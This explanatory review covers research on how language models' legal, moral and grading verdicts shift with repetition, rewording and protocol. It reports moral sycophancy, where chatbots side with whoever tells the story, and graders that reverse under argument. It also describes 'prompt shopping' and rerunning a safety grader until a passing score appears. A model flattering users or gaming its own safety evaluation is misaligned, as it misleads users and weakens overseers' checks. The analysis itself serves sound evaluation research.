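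Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, made a similar comparison using 138 short insurance disputes, based on real policies, that more than 1,300 people had already judged. GPT-4, the best predictor of the 15 models, matched the majority of people in 83% of disputes after the researchers fitted its cut-off between yes and no to the human answers. Always answering that the policy covers the loss would have matched the majority in 61%.

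In one dispute, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint. The tub cracks, and the paint seeps through the floor and damages the walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered this loss, but GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability 85 percentage points higher than "not covered". A judge who repeated the question in new chats would have got "covered" about nine times in ten and could have mistaken this for a consensus among speakers.

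Eric Martínez, whose work Purushothama and colleagues summarise, is more favourable to the models, though his numbers are similar. He found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of phrases taken from American court cases. He argues that under controlled conditions models can track the lay consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning when it is.

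### Rewording the question

Newsom asked the same question each time, while Grimmelmann and colleagues varied the model, the wording and the settings. They used examples from *Generative Interpretation* (2024), an article by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman that Newsom had cited with approval.

One example was a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the day either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. Arbel and Hoffman asked an OpenAI model which filing counted, and it gave a probability of 94.72% to "second" as the next word and 0.68% to "first". OpenAI has since withdrawn that model. When Grimmelmann and colleagues asked a later version the same question, it favoured "first" by more than two to one.

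The later version's preference also depended on grammar. "First" was twice as likely as "second" in a sentence about "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" in one about "the date of the ___ filing". When the researchers made the question multiple choice, most versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 preferred option A, whichever date it contained. GPT-4 models seemed less sensitive to the order of the options but often refused to choose. They gave noncommittal replies about 80% of the time with the spouses' names in one order and about 50% with the names swapped.

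Another example was whether "flood" in an insurance policy includes man-made floods. Models represent text as lists of numbers, which researchers can compare to estimate how closely two texts are related. Arbel and Hoffman used ten models to compare the policy clause with various causes of flooding. Natural and man-made causes were intermingled in the results, which they took as support for reading the clause to cover both. Grimmelmann and colleagues kept the models, the data and the basic measure of similarity, but changed the reference point for the measurements and the way of rescaling them, two choices the article had not discussed. One change weakened the result, and the other made the analysis fail its own quality check, which used unrelated terms. With both changes, natural causes separated from man-made ones. All four versions were defensible, so a party could have run them all and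 filed the one it preferred.

The law professor Jonathan Choi tested rewording on a larger scale. He took five contract disputes from *Generative Interpretation* and had Claude 3.5 reword each 2,000 times. For each version, he compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two possible answers. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found that the results varied considerably with the wording across models, training methods and ways of processing the output.

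However, the spread of probabilities doesn't measure how often the favoured answer changes. If rewording moves the probability of "yes" between 55% and 95%, the model always favours "yes", but a range from 30% to 70% is just as wide and includes both answers. Some of Claude's rewordings also changed the text substantially, so some shifts may reflect a real difference in the question. And 10,000 versions of five disputes can't show how common the problem is across disputes.

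*Prompting from the bench* uses many more disputes and fewer wordings. It put each of the 138 insurance disputes to 15 models in nine forms. The plainest form asked whether the policyholder "is covered by the insurance—yes or no". Others reversed this to "no or yes", added a "not", asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered options A and B in either order. The study compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of sampling a reply, which largely excludes the random variation that Newsom saw. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute, the model favoured coverage under some forms but not others.

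That number makes the models' views look more erratic than they probably were. Most of the 15 were small, and three gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when the question was in its plainest form. A model that answers "yes" to everything will seem to reverse itself as soon as the question becomes "is John not covered?", though it never had a view on the dispute. Some of the forms, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered, are hard for people too. GPT-4 did much better than the total suggests:

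| Forms that gave GPT-4's more common answer | Number of disputes |
|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 4 |
| 6 of 9 | 9 |
| 7 of 9 | 57 |
| 8 of 9 | 63 |
| All 9 | 5 |

On average, 7.4 of the nine forms gave the same answer. This is fairly steady for someone who asks once in plain words, but much less reassuring if the person asking wants a particular result, because in 133 of the 138 disputes they could get either answer by choosing the right form. Dropping the four forms that caused the most trouble helps only partly, since the remaining five agreed in just 33% of cases across all the models.

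In a follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, with fewer question forms and new human judgments. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording, which makes it harder to get a preferred verdict by rephrasing the question. But its answers still didn't correlate well with people's. The improvement therefore doesn't help Newsom's project much, since a judge looking for the ordinary meaning needs answers that match what speakers think, and a consistent mismatch is harder to notice than an erratic one.

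Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, respond to their critics with a test that has a known answer. They hid a term from real contracts and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the text. Laypeople were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88% of the time. Models with different training kept giving the same answer across various prompts. This is good evidence that models can be consistent and correct when a contract contains enough clues.

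The models' accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had agreed on something unusual, but was still higher than that of every group of people. Arbel and Hoffman infer that models could also recover many terms that the parties never wrote down, at least where they had not deliberately disagreed. That inference is plausible for ordinary gaps in contracts, but it doesn't carry over easily to "physically restrained", where the text is complete and the appeals courts have split over how broadly the phrase applies.

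### Unreported queries

At least one other judge has followed Newsom's example. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals overturned a woman's conviction for leaving her dog in a car on a hot day, because the prosecution hadn't proved that the heat would harm the dog. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. Grimmelmann and colleagues recount that Deahl and his clerks asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes at 98°F with the windows slightly open, and got an unequivocal yes. When they asked about leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F, a situation resembling an older case that had ended in a reversal, the answers amounted to "it depends".

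Deahl used the contrast to argue that the danger of a hot car is common knowledge, but warned that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for such knowledge. His questions came closer than Newsom's to asking for a verdict on the facts. Only one of Deahl's questions named a breed, so they differed in more than temperature. Without further queries, a reader can't tell whether naming the breed affected the answer.

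Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, warn that some features of chatbots may encourage misuse or "intentional abuse" by people interpreting the law. They made subtle changes to Newsom's queries about landscaping and physical restraint, aiming to get the opposite judgments. They did this openly, as a stress test, but a lawyer could do the same in private and quote only the version that worked, a practice that Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

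Like the shop in the headphones dispute, a lawyer can repeat a question word for word in new chats and put only a favourable answer in a brief. The opposing lawyer can run the query again, but a different answer would show only that the model's answers vary, and the company may have withdrawn the model by the time of an appeal. A judge who repeats a question this way in chambers faces less scrutiny, because the parties may first learn of the query from the published opinion.

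Newsom pointed out in *Snell* that judges can already shop among dictionaries and rarely explain their choice. He thought chatbots might help, since a judge can publish the questions and the full answers. But if a judge runs a chat and doesn't mention it, nobody else can look it up the way they could an omitted dictionary.

Newsom followed his own suggestion. His appendix gives the question, the date and all 30 replies, and the opinion names the model versions. It also reports the repeated question in the same chat and the clerk's query at temperature 0, both of which he could easily have left out. Anyone can therefore check his common core against the replies and see what the replies leave open. Readers still have to take his word that there were no other replies, because someone less scrupulous could run 300 queries and print 30 in the same format. They could confirm the number independently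 only if the interface archived every run.

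## Everyday moral disputes from Reddit

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", members describe a conflict in their own words and ask whether they were in the wrong, and readers comment on who was at fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave 2,939 of these posts to four models, first unchanged and then in eleven edited versions. The models rarely changed their verdict when given the same post again word for word, but did so much more often when the story was retold or the verdict was asked for in another way.

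### Repeats, small edits and a new narrator

The posts date from January to March 2025, which made it less likely that the models had seen them in training. The models ran at temperature 0.4 and chose among the forum's five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, nobody is, or the post doesn't give enough information. Each model judged every unedited post three times to provide the reference verdicts.

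Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the edited versions. Three of the edits were small, such as removing a sentence or adding a remark about the weather. Two rewrote the narration, and six added a sentence meant to sway the verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict.

| Model | Unedited posts without three identical verdicts | Flips after small edits | Flips after new narration | Flips after a persuasive sentence |
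|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the small edits as mostly harmless because 7.5% lies within the 4–13% range for unedited posts. But the first column measures how often three runs fail to match, while the others measure how often one further run differs from the most common verdict of those three. Three runs have more chances to disagree than one. If a model gives its less common verdict on a post 10% of the time, three runs will fail to match 27% of the time, but one further run will differ from the most common verdict only 12% of the time.

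With two possible verdicts, the flip rate for a plain repeat works out to between a third and two-thirds of the figure in the first column. For GPT-4.1 that is 1.3% to 2.6%, well below the 7.3% after small edits. Claude and Qwen also flipped more after small edits than plain repetition would explain, but DeepSeek didn't. So the small edits probably changed some verdicts. At least one edit wasn't trivial, as it removed the narrator's age, height and weight from a post about body image.

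Changing the narration had the larger effect. One rewrite kept the first person but dropped the forum's slang, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" began with "Am I at fault". It flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The other rewrite put the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", and flipped 27.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute these flips to narrative perspective, but they also changed the instructions and the names of the verdicts to suit each rewrite. The first rewrite flipped a fifth of the verdicts without changing who was speaking, so much of the effect may come from the missing slang and the new verdict names.

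The cause matters little to someone who wants a particular verdict, since a chatbot can rewrite the post in seconds. Switching models worked about as well as rewriting. On average, two models gave different verdicts on the same unedited post 29.2% of the time.

Some flips don't affect whether the narrator is to blame, such as a move from "the other party is at fault" to "nobody is". Across all the edits, 58% of flips did affect this, with 5,426 going against the narrator and 3,283 in the narrator's favour. Making one random edit would therefore be a risk for a narrator who had to accept the result, but not for one who could discard bad results.

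### The girlfriend's tea

One post came from a man who had often seen his girlfriend of three years suffer severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asked for an Earl Grey while he was making tea, he asked if she was sure and tried to nudge her to reconsider. She felt judged, and worried that if the tea did make her anxious, she wouldn't be able to talk to him about it. He wanted to know whether he was wrong to question her decision.

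Three of the four models gave the verdict that nobody was at fault, and the fourth put the girlfriend at fault. One edit replaced the poster's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The events stayed the same, but three models now put him at fault. Claude's explanation described him as "paternalistic" and Qwen's as "judgmental and unsupportive". Of the post's 26 flips, 24 changed whether he was to blame.

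The new sentence was meant to help him, but his confidence counted against him. A model that simply sides with confident users should have cleared him more readily. Across the dataset, self-justifying sentences also raised the share of verdicts against the narrator, by 1.9 percentage points on average. A sentence reporting that other people thought the narrator was wrong raised it by 4.3 points. Of the sentences meant to help the narrator, the most effective was a claim that the other party had behaved this way before.

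A shopper could use this by leaving out any self-defence and describing a pattern of bad behaviour on the other side. The average effects are small, though, and the self-justifying edit also changed other parts of the post. Gemini was told to remove or replace anything that contradicted the new claim, and in one post it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". Regret is a reason to judge someone more kindly, so removing it may explain part of the backfire. The edit also removed the question that showed the man with the tea had doubts.

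### Which verdicts tip most easily

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also ran 200 of the unedited posts fifteen times each and calculated the normalised entropy of the verdicts, a measure of their spread. Posts with higher entropy flipped more often after an edit. The correlation is between 0.37 and 0.71 in the abstract, depending on the model, but in the body of the paper it ranges from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The lower figures are preferable because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva explain how they calculated them. They used runs 2 to 15 for the entropy and run 1 for the reference verdict, so no run counted towards both.

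Someone who has already got two different verdicts by repeating a question can therefore expect rewording to work too. Some verdicts would change even without the rewording, because each edited post is also a fresh run. At an entropy of 0.4, the fitted curves predict that 35% to 55% of verdicts will flip after an edit. But at roughly that entropy (a 14-to-6 split in verdicts), two runs of the unedited post disagree 42% of the time, so rewording adds little to repetition on posts like these.

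Rewording a post succeeds most often on close disputes, but its advantage to a shopper over simply asking again is greatest on posts that look settled. At an entropy of 0.05, two runs on the unedited post would disagree only about 3% of the time, and by the formula for repeated tries, five repeats would turn up the rarer verdict about 7% of the time. The curves predict that a single edit will flip 15% to 25% of such verdicts.

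Verdicts that nobody or everybody was at fault flipped most often, and verdicts against the other party flipped least often. The paper reports flip rates of 8.9% to 54.0% for these groups, which are too high to fit its overall average of 12.4%, so the order of the groups is more trustworthy than the rates.

### Asking for the verdict in another way

A protocol is the way someone elicits a verdict, including the instructions, the order of steps and the format of the answer. In the main experiment, each model gave its verdict and then explained it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tried three other protocols. In the first, the model gave its explanation before its verdict. In the second, they moved the instructions into the system prompt, which is text that a developer places ahead of the user's message. In the third, they sent the post without instructions and used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the free-form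 replies into the five verdicts. The table shows how often each alternative changed the verdict on 100 unedited posts.

| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent verdicts of the four models when the same post was repeated, but moving the instructions flipped 39% of its verdicts. A test that only repeated posts would have made it look like the safest choice.

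Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol affects verdicts more than anything else they varied. Their figures don't fully support this, because the protocol tests used a sample with equal numbers of the four main verdicts. In the full dataset, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and these were the most stable under every change tested. Between protocols, 40.5% of them changed, compared with about 80% of the others. The sample therefore has a larger share of unstable verdicts than the full dataset, and on ordinary posts, changing the protocol may have no more effect than changing the narration.

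Sorting errors must also account for some of the apparent flips behind the 55% for posts sent without instructions. GPT-4.1-mini, which sorted the replies, agreed with two human raters on only 48% and 56% of the replies they checked, while the raters agreed with each other on 68%. The sorting was much more reliable on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator.

On that question, 38.2% of verdicts put the narrator alone at fault with the usual instructions, compared with 9.2% without them. Another 21.0% of the replies without instructions contained no verdict. GPT-4.1-mini sorted too many replies into "no verdict", which probably exaggerates the drop, but the free-form replies did tend to offer sympathy and practical advice. A narrator who wants support can paste in the story without asking for a verdict. The other person in the quarrel can add the list of five verdicts to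 the same story and have a much better chance of a reply that blames the narrator.

Four models that reason at length before answering also flipped 19.4% of their verdicts overall on the larger sample of 1,200 posts from which the protocol tests came. The rates ranged from 17.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. It isn't fair to compare the 19.4% with the 12.4% for ordinary models on the full dataset, as the paper does, because the sample has a high share of fragile verdicts. The 19.4% is a little below the 22% to 28% by which the structured protocols differed from one another.

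In nearly half of the reasoning texts, the model checked its conclusion against the facts or considered an alternative. When the model did this under all three protocols, its verdicts matched across protocols only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it did this under none. When one model checked its conclusion on a post, the others did too 85% of the time, which suggests that difficult posts cause both the checking and the changes in verdict.

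### Telling the other side's story

The man with the tea told his own side, but his girlfriend could also have asked a chatbot whether she was wrong to feel judged. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when both people in a conflict ask. They took 1,591 posts in which Reddit's readers had judged the narrator not at fault and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's side. Eleven models then had to judge the narrator of each version either at fault or not at fault.

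On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs. In one pair, a daughter asks if she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the retold version, the mother asks if she was wrong to call her daughter young and stupid during an argument about birth control. Gemini cleared the daughter and faulted the mother, but GPT-4o cleared both.

Cheng and colleagues call this moral sycophancy, where sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. The two-verdict format inflates the measured rate somewhat, because a model that would have answered "nobody is at fault" had to clear both narrators, which is not a contradiction. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, found that 52% of the retold stories had lost important details. Using only the faithful pairs lowered the rate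 by 13 percentage points.

Lost details are a serious flaw in a test of sycophancy, since a model can't fault someone for conduct the story omits. They matter less for predicting what happens in a real quarrel, because people who tell their own side also leave out details that make them look bad. A model that judges each account fairly may then clear both people in the quarrel.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test with newer models on 1,000 pairs of the same kind. They used both the programming interface (API), which most such research uses, and the ordinary chat website. The table shows how often each model cleared both sides.

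| Model | Programmers' interface | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models cleared both sides far less often through the programmers' interface than the 48% average for the older models, but they did so about twice as often on their chat websites as through the interface. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern. Companies may give their chat websites extra instructions to be warm and supportive, but Klem and Peters couldn't establish which feature was responsible. Wang's caveat probably applies to these rates too, because the pairs come from the same collection.

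On the websites, the researchers entered each story into three fresh chats. In 91.4% of the pairs, the chatbot either cleared both sides all three times or never did. The individual verdicts may have varied more than this, since faulting one narrator counts the same as faulting the other. Still, chance explains little of the result. These chatbots lean towards whoever is telling the story, and asking the same question again would seldom reveal that bias.

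Reasoning may reduce the lean. Wang found that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cleared both sides in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek's V3, which doesn't reason at length. This comparison covers only two models, and 49% is still high.

### Kidneys and white lies

Verdicts on Reddit quarrels have little effect on the models' users beyond the quarrel itself. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) examines decisions about medical care. Two patients need the same kidney, and they are alike except that Patient B drank heavily, smoked, used drugs or ate badly. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. They gave each configuration every version of the case in ten fresh sessions at temperature 1.

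Some questions called for a rating, such as how responsible Patient B was for the kidney failure. The median configuration gave its most common rating in 63% to 84% of sessions, depending on the question. The scales had five or seven points, and moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" counted as a change, which helps explain why the ratings look much less stable than the Reddit verdicts. When asked who should get the kidney, most configurations chose to decide at random in nearly every session, whereas 67.6% of people in an earlier study had chosen Patient A.

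Asking again would not have helped someone who wanted a model's support for choosing Patient A, at least with most configurations. Switching to Llama 4 Scout would have worked right away, since it chose Patient A almost every time. Changing the medical setting could work too. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to decide at random in every session about kidneys and lung cancer treatment, but when the patients needed a hip replacement, it chose the non-smoker 85% of the time. That distinction may be sensible, because the hip case mentions that smoking makes infections after surgery more likely. Even so, a user who got ten identical answers about kidneys could not have predicted the answer about hips from them.

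The other August study seems to show much greater instability. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models contradict themselves within a single school of ethics. They used deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism (which judges acts by their consequences) and virtue ethics (which focuses on the character of the person acting). For each school, they wrote three prompts about each of four situations. They gave the prompts to three small open models, translated the answers into formal logic and checked each pair for contradictions.

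They report contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from one situation under one school, in which someone tells a dying mother with dementia that her late husband is at the grocery store. It amounts to seven of nine pairs. Adding up the results for all four situations gives contradictions in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics. (The paper prints averages of 22% and 13.75% for the last two, but its own rows give 19% and 8%.)

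Even these lower rates don't show that the models reversed their verdicts. One prompt about the dying mother asked whether it was right to lie to her, and another asked whether it was right to tell her the truth. In the example Nokhiz and colleagues work through, one answer made the morality of the lie depend on motives and consequences. The other made it depend on weighing honesty against harm while considering the long term. Under their logic the two answers conflict, but most readers would probably find them compatible. The study also never repeated a prompt unchanged, so it can't separate the effect of rewording from ordinary variation between runs.

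### Effects on the person who asks

A favourable verdict can influence the person who obtained it as well as the person they show it to. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this early on in *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), using versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. According to Nokhiz and colleagues' summary, ChatGPT's advice was inconsistent, yet it shifted people's moral judgments, and they underestimated its influence. OpenAI has replaced that version of ChatGPT many times since, but the finding about readers could easily still hold.

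Cheng and colleagues have since run experiments with users on conflicts like those posted on the Reddit forum. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that people who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right, by 43% to 62% in imagined conflicts and by 25% in a live chat. This happened even when the replies sounded less human, and whether or not people thought they came from an AI.

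In all the studies of repeated questions described here, researchers repeated the questions, so the results show what users could get by asking again but not how many users try. Those who do are not necessarily trying to deceive anyone. Someone hurt by the first reply may ask again, stop at a kinder one and come to believe it. The kinder reply may also make them less likely to apologise to the other person. When Cheng's participants wrote letters to the other party in the conflict, 75% of those who had read non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

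## AI graders that decide pass or fail

A person can ignore a chatbot's verdict on a quarrel, but when a model works as a grader, software often acts on the verdict before anyone has read it. A developer testing a new model may send it thousands of risky requests and have a grader mark each reply safe or unsafe. Websites use graders to decide which posts to remove. Many public leaderboards rank models by having a grader pick the better of two answers to the same question.

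Many of the questions graders answer are contested. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six graders a chatbot's replies to 300 questions, many of which asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by marking most of the replies unsafe, on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all. A financial regulator might agree, but a customer who had received sensible advice might not.

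"Evasive" is just as hard to define. If a user asks whether a model would support some political position, and the model sets out both sides without choosing, one reader may call the reply balanced and another may call it evasive.

### Nine recent graders on borderline cases

In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models on 14 grading tasks. The models had to decide whether a reply was safe, whether a text was toxic, whether an AI had written it, and whether a reply about politics hedged or refused to answer. The researchers posed each kind of question both as a choice between two verdicts and as a rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

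The researchers recorded a first verdict on each item, then ran three tests that should not change it. They repeated the identical request ten times. In another ten runs, they added a new string of 64 random characters to the instructions and told the grader to ignore it. They showed the grader two opposing arguments in both orders. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed.

| Grader | Identical request | Random characters | Arguments swapped |
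|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 1.1% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.1% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| Grok-4.1 | 3.1% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.6% | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.4% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 11.7% | 11.8% | 5.4% |

The paper reports an average of 2% to 9% across the three tests, depending on the model, although the figures for Grok-4.1 Reasoning average 9.6%. The graders ran at temperature 0 if they supported it and at their default temperature otherwise.

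For every model, adding random characters changed more verdicts than plain repetition did. Meta's researchers estimate that the random string produces about as much variation as a temperature of 0.5. Anyone who can add meaningless text to a grader's input may therefore get new chances at a different verdict, even when the operator has fixed the temperature at 0. In the experiment the string went into the system prompt, which someone posting on a website can't edit, and the researchers didn't test whether adding it to the post itself works as well.

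Far more verdicts changed when the researchers argued against them. Scripted objections changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, and another model that adapted its arguments over ten turns changed 62% to 91%. As with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the split appeals, a model that kept its verdicts when asked again could still give way to argument. Claude 4.6 Opus changed its verdicts least often of the nine models when the question was repeated, but it was the fourth easiest to persuade.

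The 14 tasks mostly used borderline items, so a grader would change its verdict less often on an ordinary mix. On an unfiltered sample from one safety dataset, the share of verdicts changed by the scripted objections was 5 to 13 percentage points lower. The researchers didn't report repetition rates for that sample, but these would presumably be lower too.

It is fairly easy to predict which verdicts will change. The best predictor was how evenly the nine models split when each judged an item once, which worked better than asking one model repeatedly. Disagreement among human labellers also helped predict changes. When a grader was told that three independent reviewers all disagreed with its two-way safety verdict, it changed 37% of verdicts on items that had split the labellers and 27% on items where they had been unanimous.

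### Coin flips, roulette and a government test

Other studies report much higher rates. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used 29 tasks, including writing, coding and ethics, each with two competing answers. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair of answers 50 times at temperature 1, picking the one they judged better each time. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict on that task.

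The rates varied widely around the average. The median was 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, but each exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 tasks. The rate reached 56% on one reasoning question, where the most common verdict appeared in only 22 of the 50 runs. This was possible because the graders could also declare a tie. Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers between runs, so the rates may reflect order as well as chance.

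Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models as graders three times each on several tasks. On MT-Bench, a set of two-part chatbot questions, the graders read two conversations and named the better one or declared a tie. The most consistent grader, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases.

Their main measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is read like Fleiss' kappa, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Qwen 3 scored 0.56 on MT-Bench and 0.79 when checking whether summaries matched their articles. The least consistent grader, Llama 3.1, scored 0.27 and 0.33. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, so it can't be read as a flip rate. If a grader marks 95% of replies safe, two runs would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 90% would give an alpha slightly below zero. Safety tests often have lopsided verdicts like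 this, so their alpha can be low even when few verdicts change.

In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, open-source software for evaluating models' safety published by a government body, the Japan AI Safety Institute. aisev doesn't specify a temperature when it calls its grader, so the company serving the model silently applies its default of 1.0. In 20 identical runs, items near the boundary switched between pass and fail, with up to about 50% disagreement on a single item.

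Tamba then fixed the temperature at 0 and tried several other settings, making 690 calls in all. The verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when the software could pick only the highest-scoring token at each step. Seven items are too few to show how much a full aisev score would vary, but the results show that an evaluator could rerun the same test and get a different verdict on some items. Tamba notes that such verdicts may decide whether a developer can deploy a model.

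### Why the rates differ

Part of the gap arises because Meta compared verdicts with a single earlier run, while Yagubyan compared them with the most common verdict of 50 runs. Yagubyan's 13.6% would be between 14% and 24% if measured Meta's way. Qwen 3's 61.3% means two runs disagreed on 26% to 39% of cases, depending on how often all three runs differed. So the small and open models were further from Meta's nine than it appears from the published numbers.

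Meta counted a score on the 1-to-5 scale as changed only if it moved by two or more points, which also lowers the scale's rates of change. After one expression of mild doubt, graders changed 14% of two-way verdicts but only 0.5% of those on the scale. A test that converts a five-point score into pass or fail can be less stable than the 0.5% suggests, because a one-point move across the pass mark changes the result.

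The tasks differ even more. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality. When the graders scored the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of safety graders, argues that a changed vote may reflect two replies that are about equally safe. Even then, someone who benefits from one verdict can keep asking until the grader gives it.

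At the other extreme, *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of AI agents that use computers, gives its grader narrow, concrete things to check. Three runs of the grader agreed on 97.5% of these checks. If every split verdict had gone against the agents, their pass rates would have moved by at most 2.33 percentage points.

A grader's consistency also depends on its settings, which can matter more than using a newer model. At temperature 0, Yagubyan's rates fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) describes a grader for students' programming homework. Over five runs, GPT-4.1 gave 15 of 23 students the same total mark every time, while the newer GPT-5 did so for only 3, and one student's marks varied by 5 points. GPT-4.1 can run at temperature 0, but the version of GPT-5 in the study requires at least 1.

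Lowering the temperature doesn't help every grader equally. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score answers from a company's chatbot. Temperature 0 removed nearly all variation from Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores but made little difference to those of the two Claude models. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that switching off sampling makes graders less accurate, but they found losses of only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no larger than the usual variation between runs.

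A model's size doesn't reliably predict how consistent its verdicts are. Yagubyan's graders were small, which may partly explain how often their verdicts changed. But Llama 3.1, the least consistent grader in *Rating Roulette*, has 70 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Qwen 3. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) repeated leaderboard comparisons ten times at temperature 0. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one leaderboard, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%.

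### Passing on the best of five runs

Suppose a developer may release a model only if a grader marks at least 90% of its replies to a safety test as safe. The developer has the grader mark the same saved replies several times, and the scores average 88%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Scores on a test of 100 replies would vary this much if each reply had an independent 4% chance of receiving its less common verdict, since √(0.04 × 0.96 / 100) is about 0.02.

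If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of n runs exceeds the mean by

2 × ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where x is the number of standard deviations above the mean, φ(x) is the density of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a run scores below x. The expression after the integral sign covers the n ways in which one run can score x while the others all score lower. For five runs, the integral is 1.16, so the best run averages 2.3 points above the true mean.

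| Runs | Average best score | Chance that at least one run reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% | 16% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 40% |
| 5 | 90.3% | 58% |
| 10 | 91.1% | 82% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 97% |

With five runs, the developer is more likely than not to have a passing report, even though the model's replies haven't changed. Researchers who rerun an AI analysis could pick a favorable result in the same way. The developer would gain much less from rerunning the grader if the rule used an average or a majority vote over a fixed number of runs.

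Whether 2 points is realistic depends mainly on the length of the test. Yagubyan writes that a 100-question test at a 13.6% flip rate would contain about 14 incorrect outcomes. But a less common verdict isn't necessarily wrong, and flips in opposite directions partly cancel out. Given how the flips were spread over the 29 tasks, the total score on a 100-question test would have a standard deviation of about 3 points.

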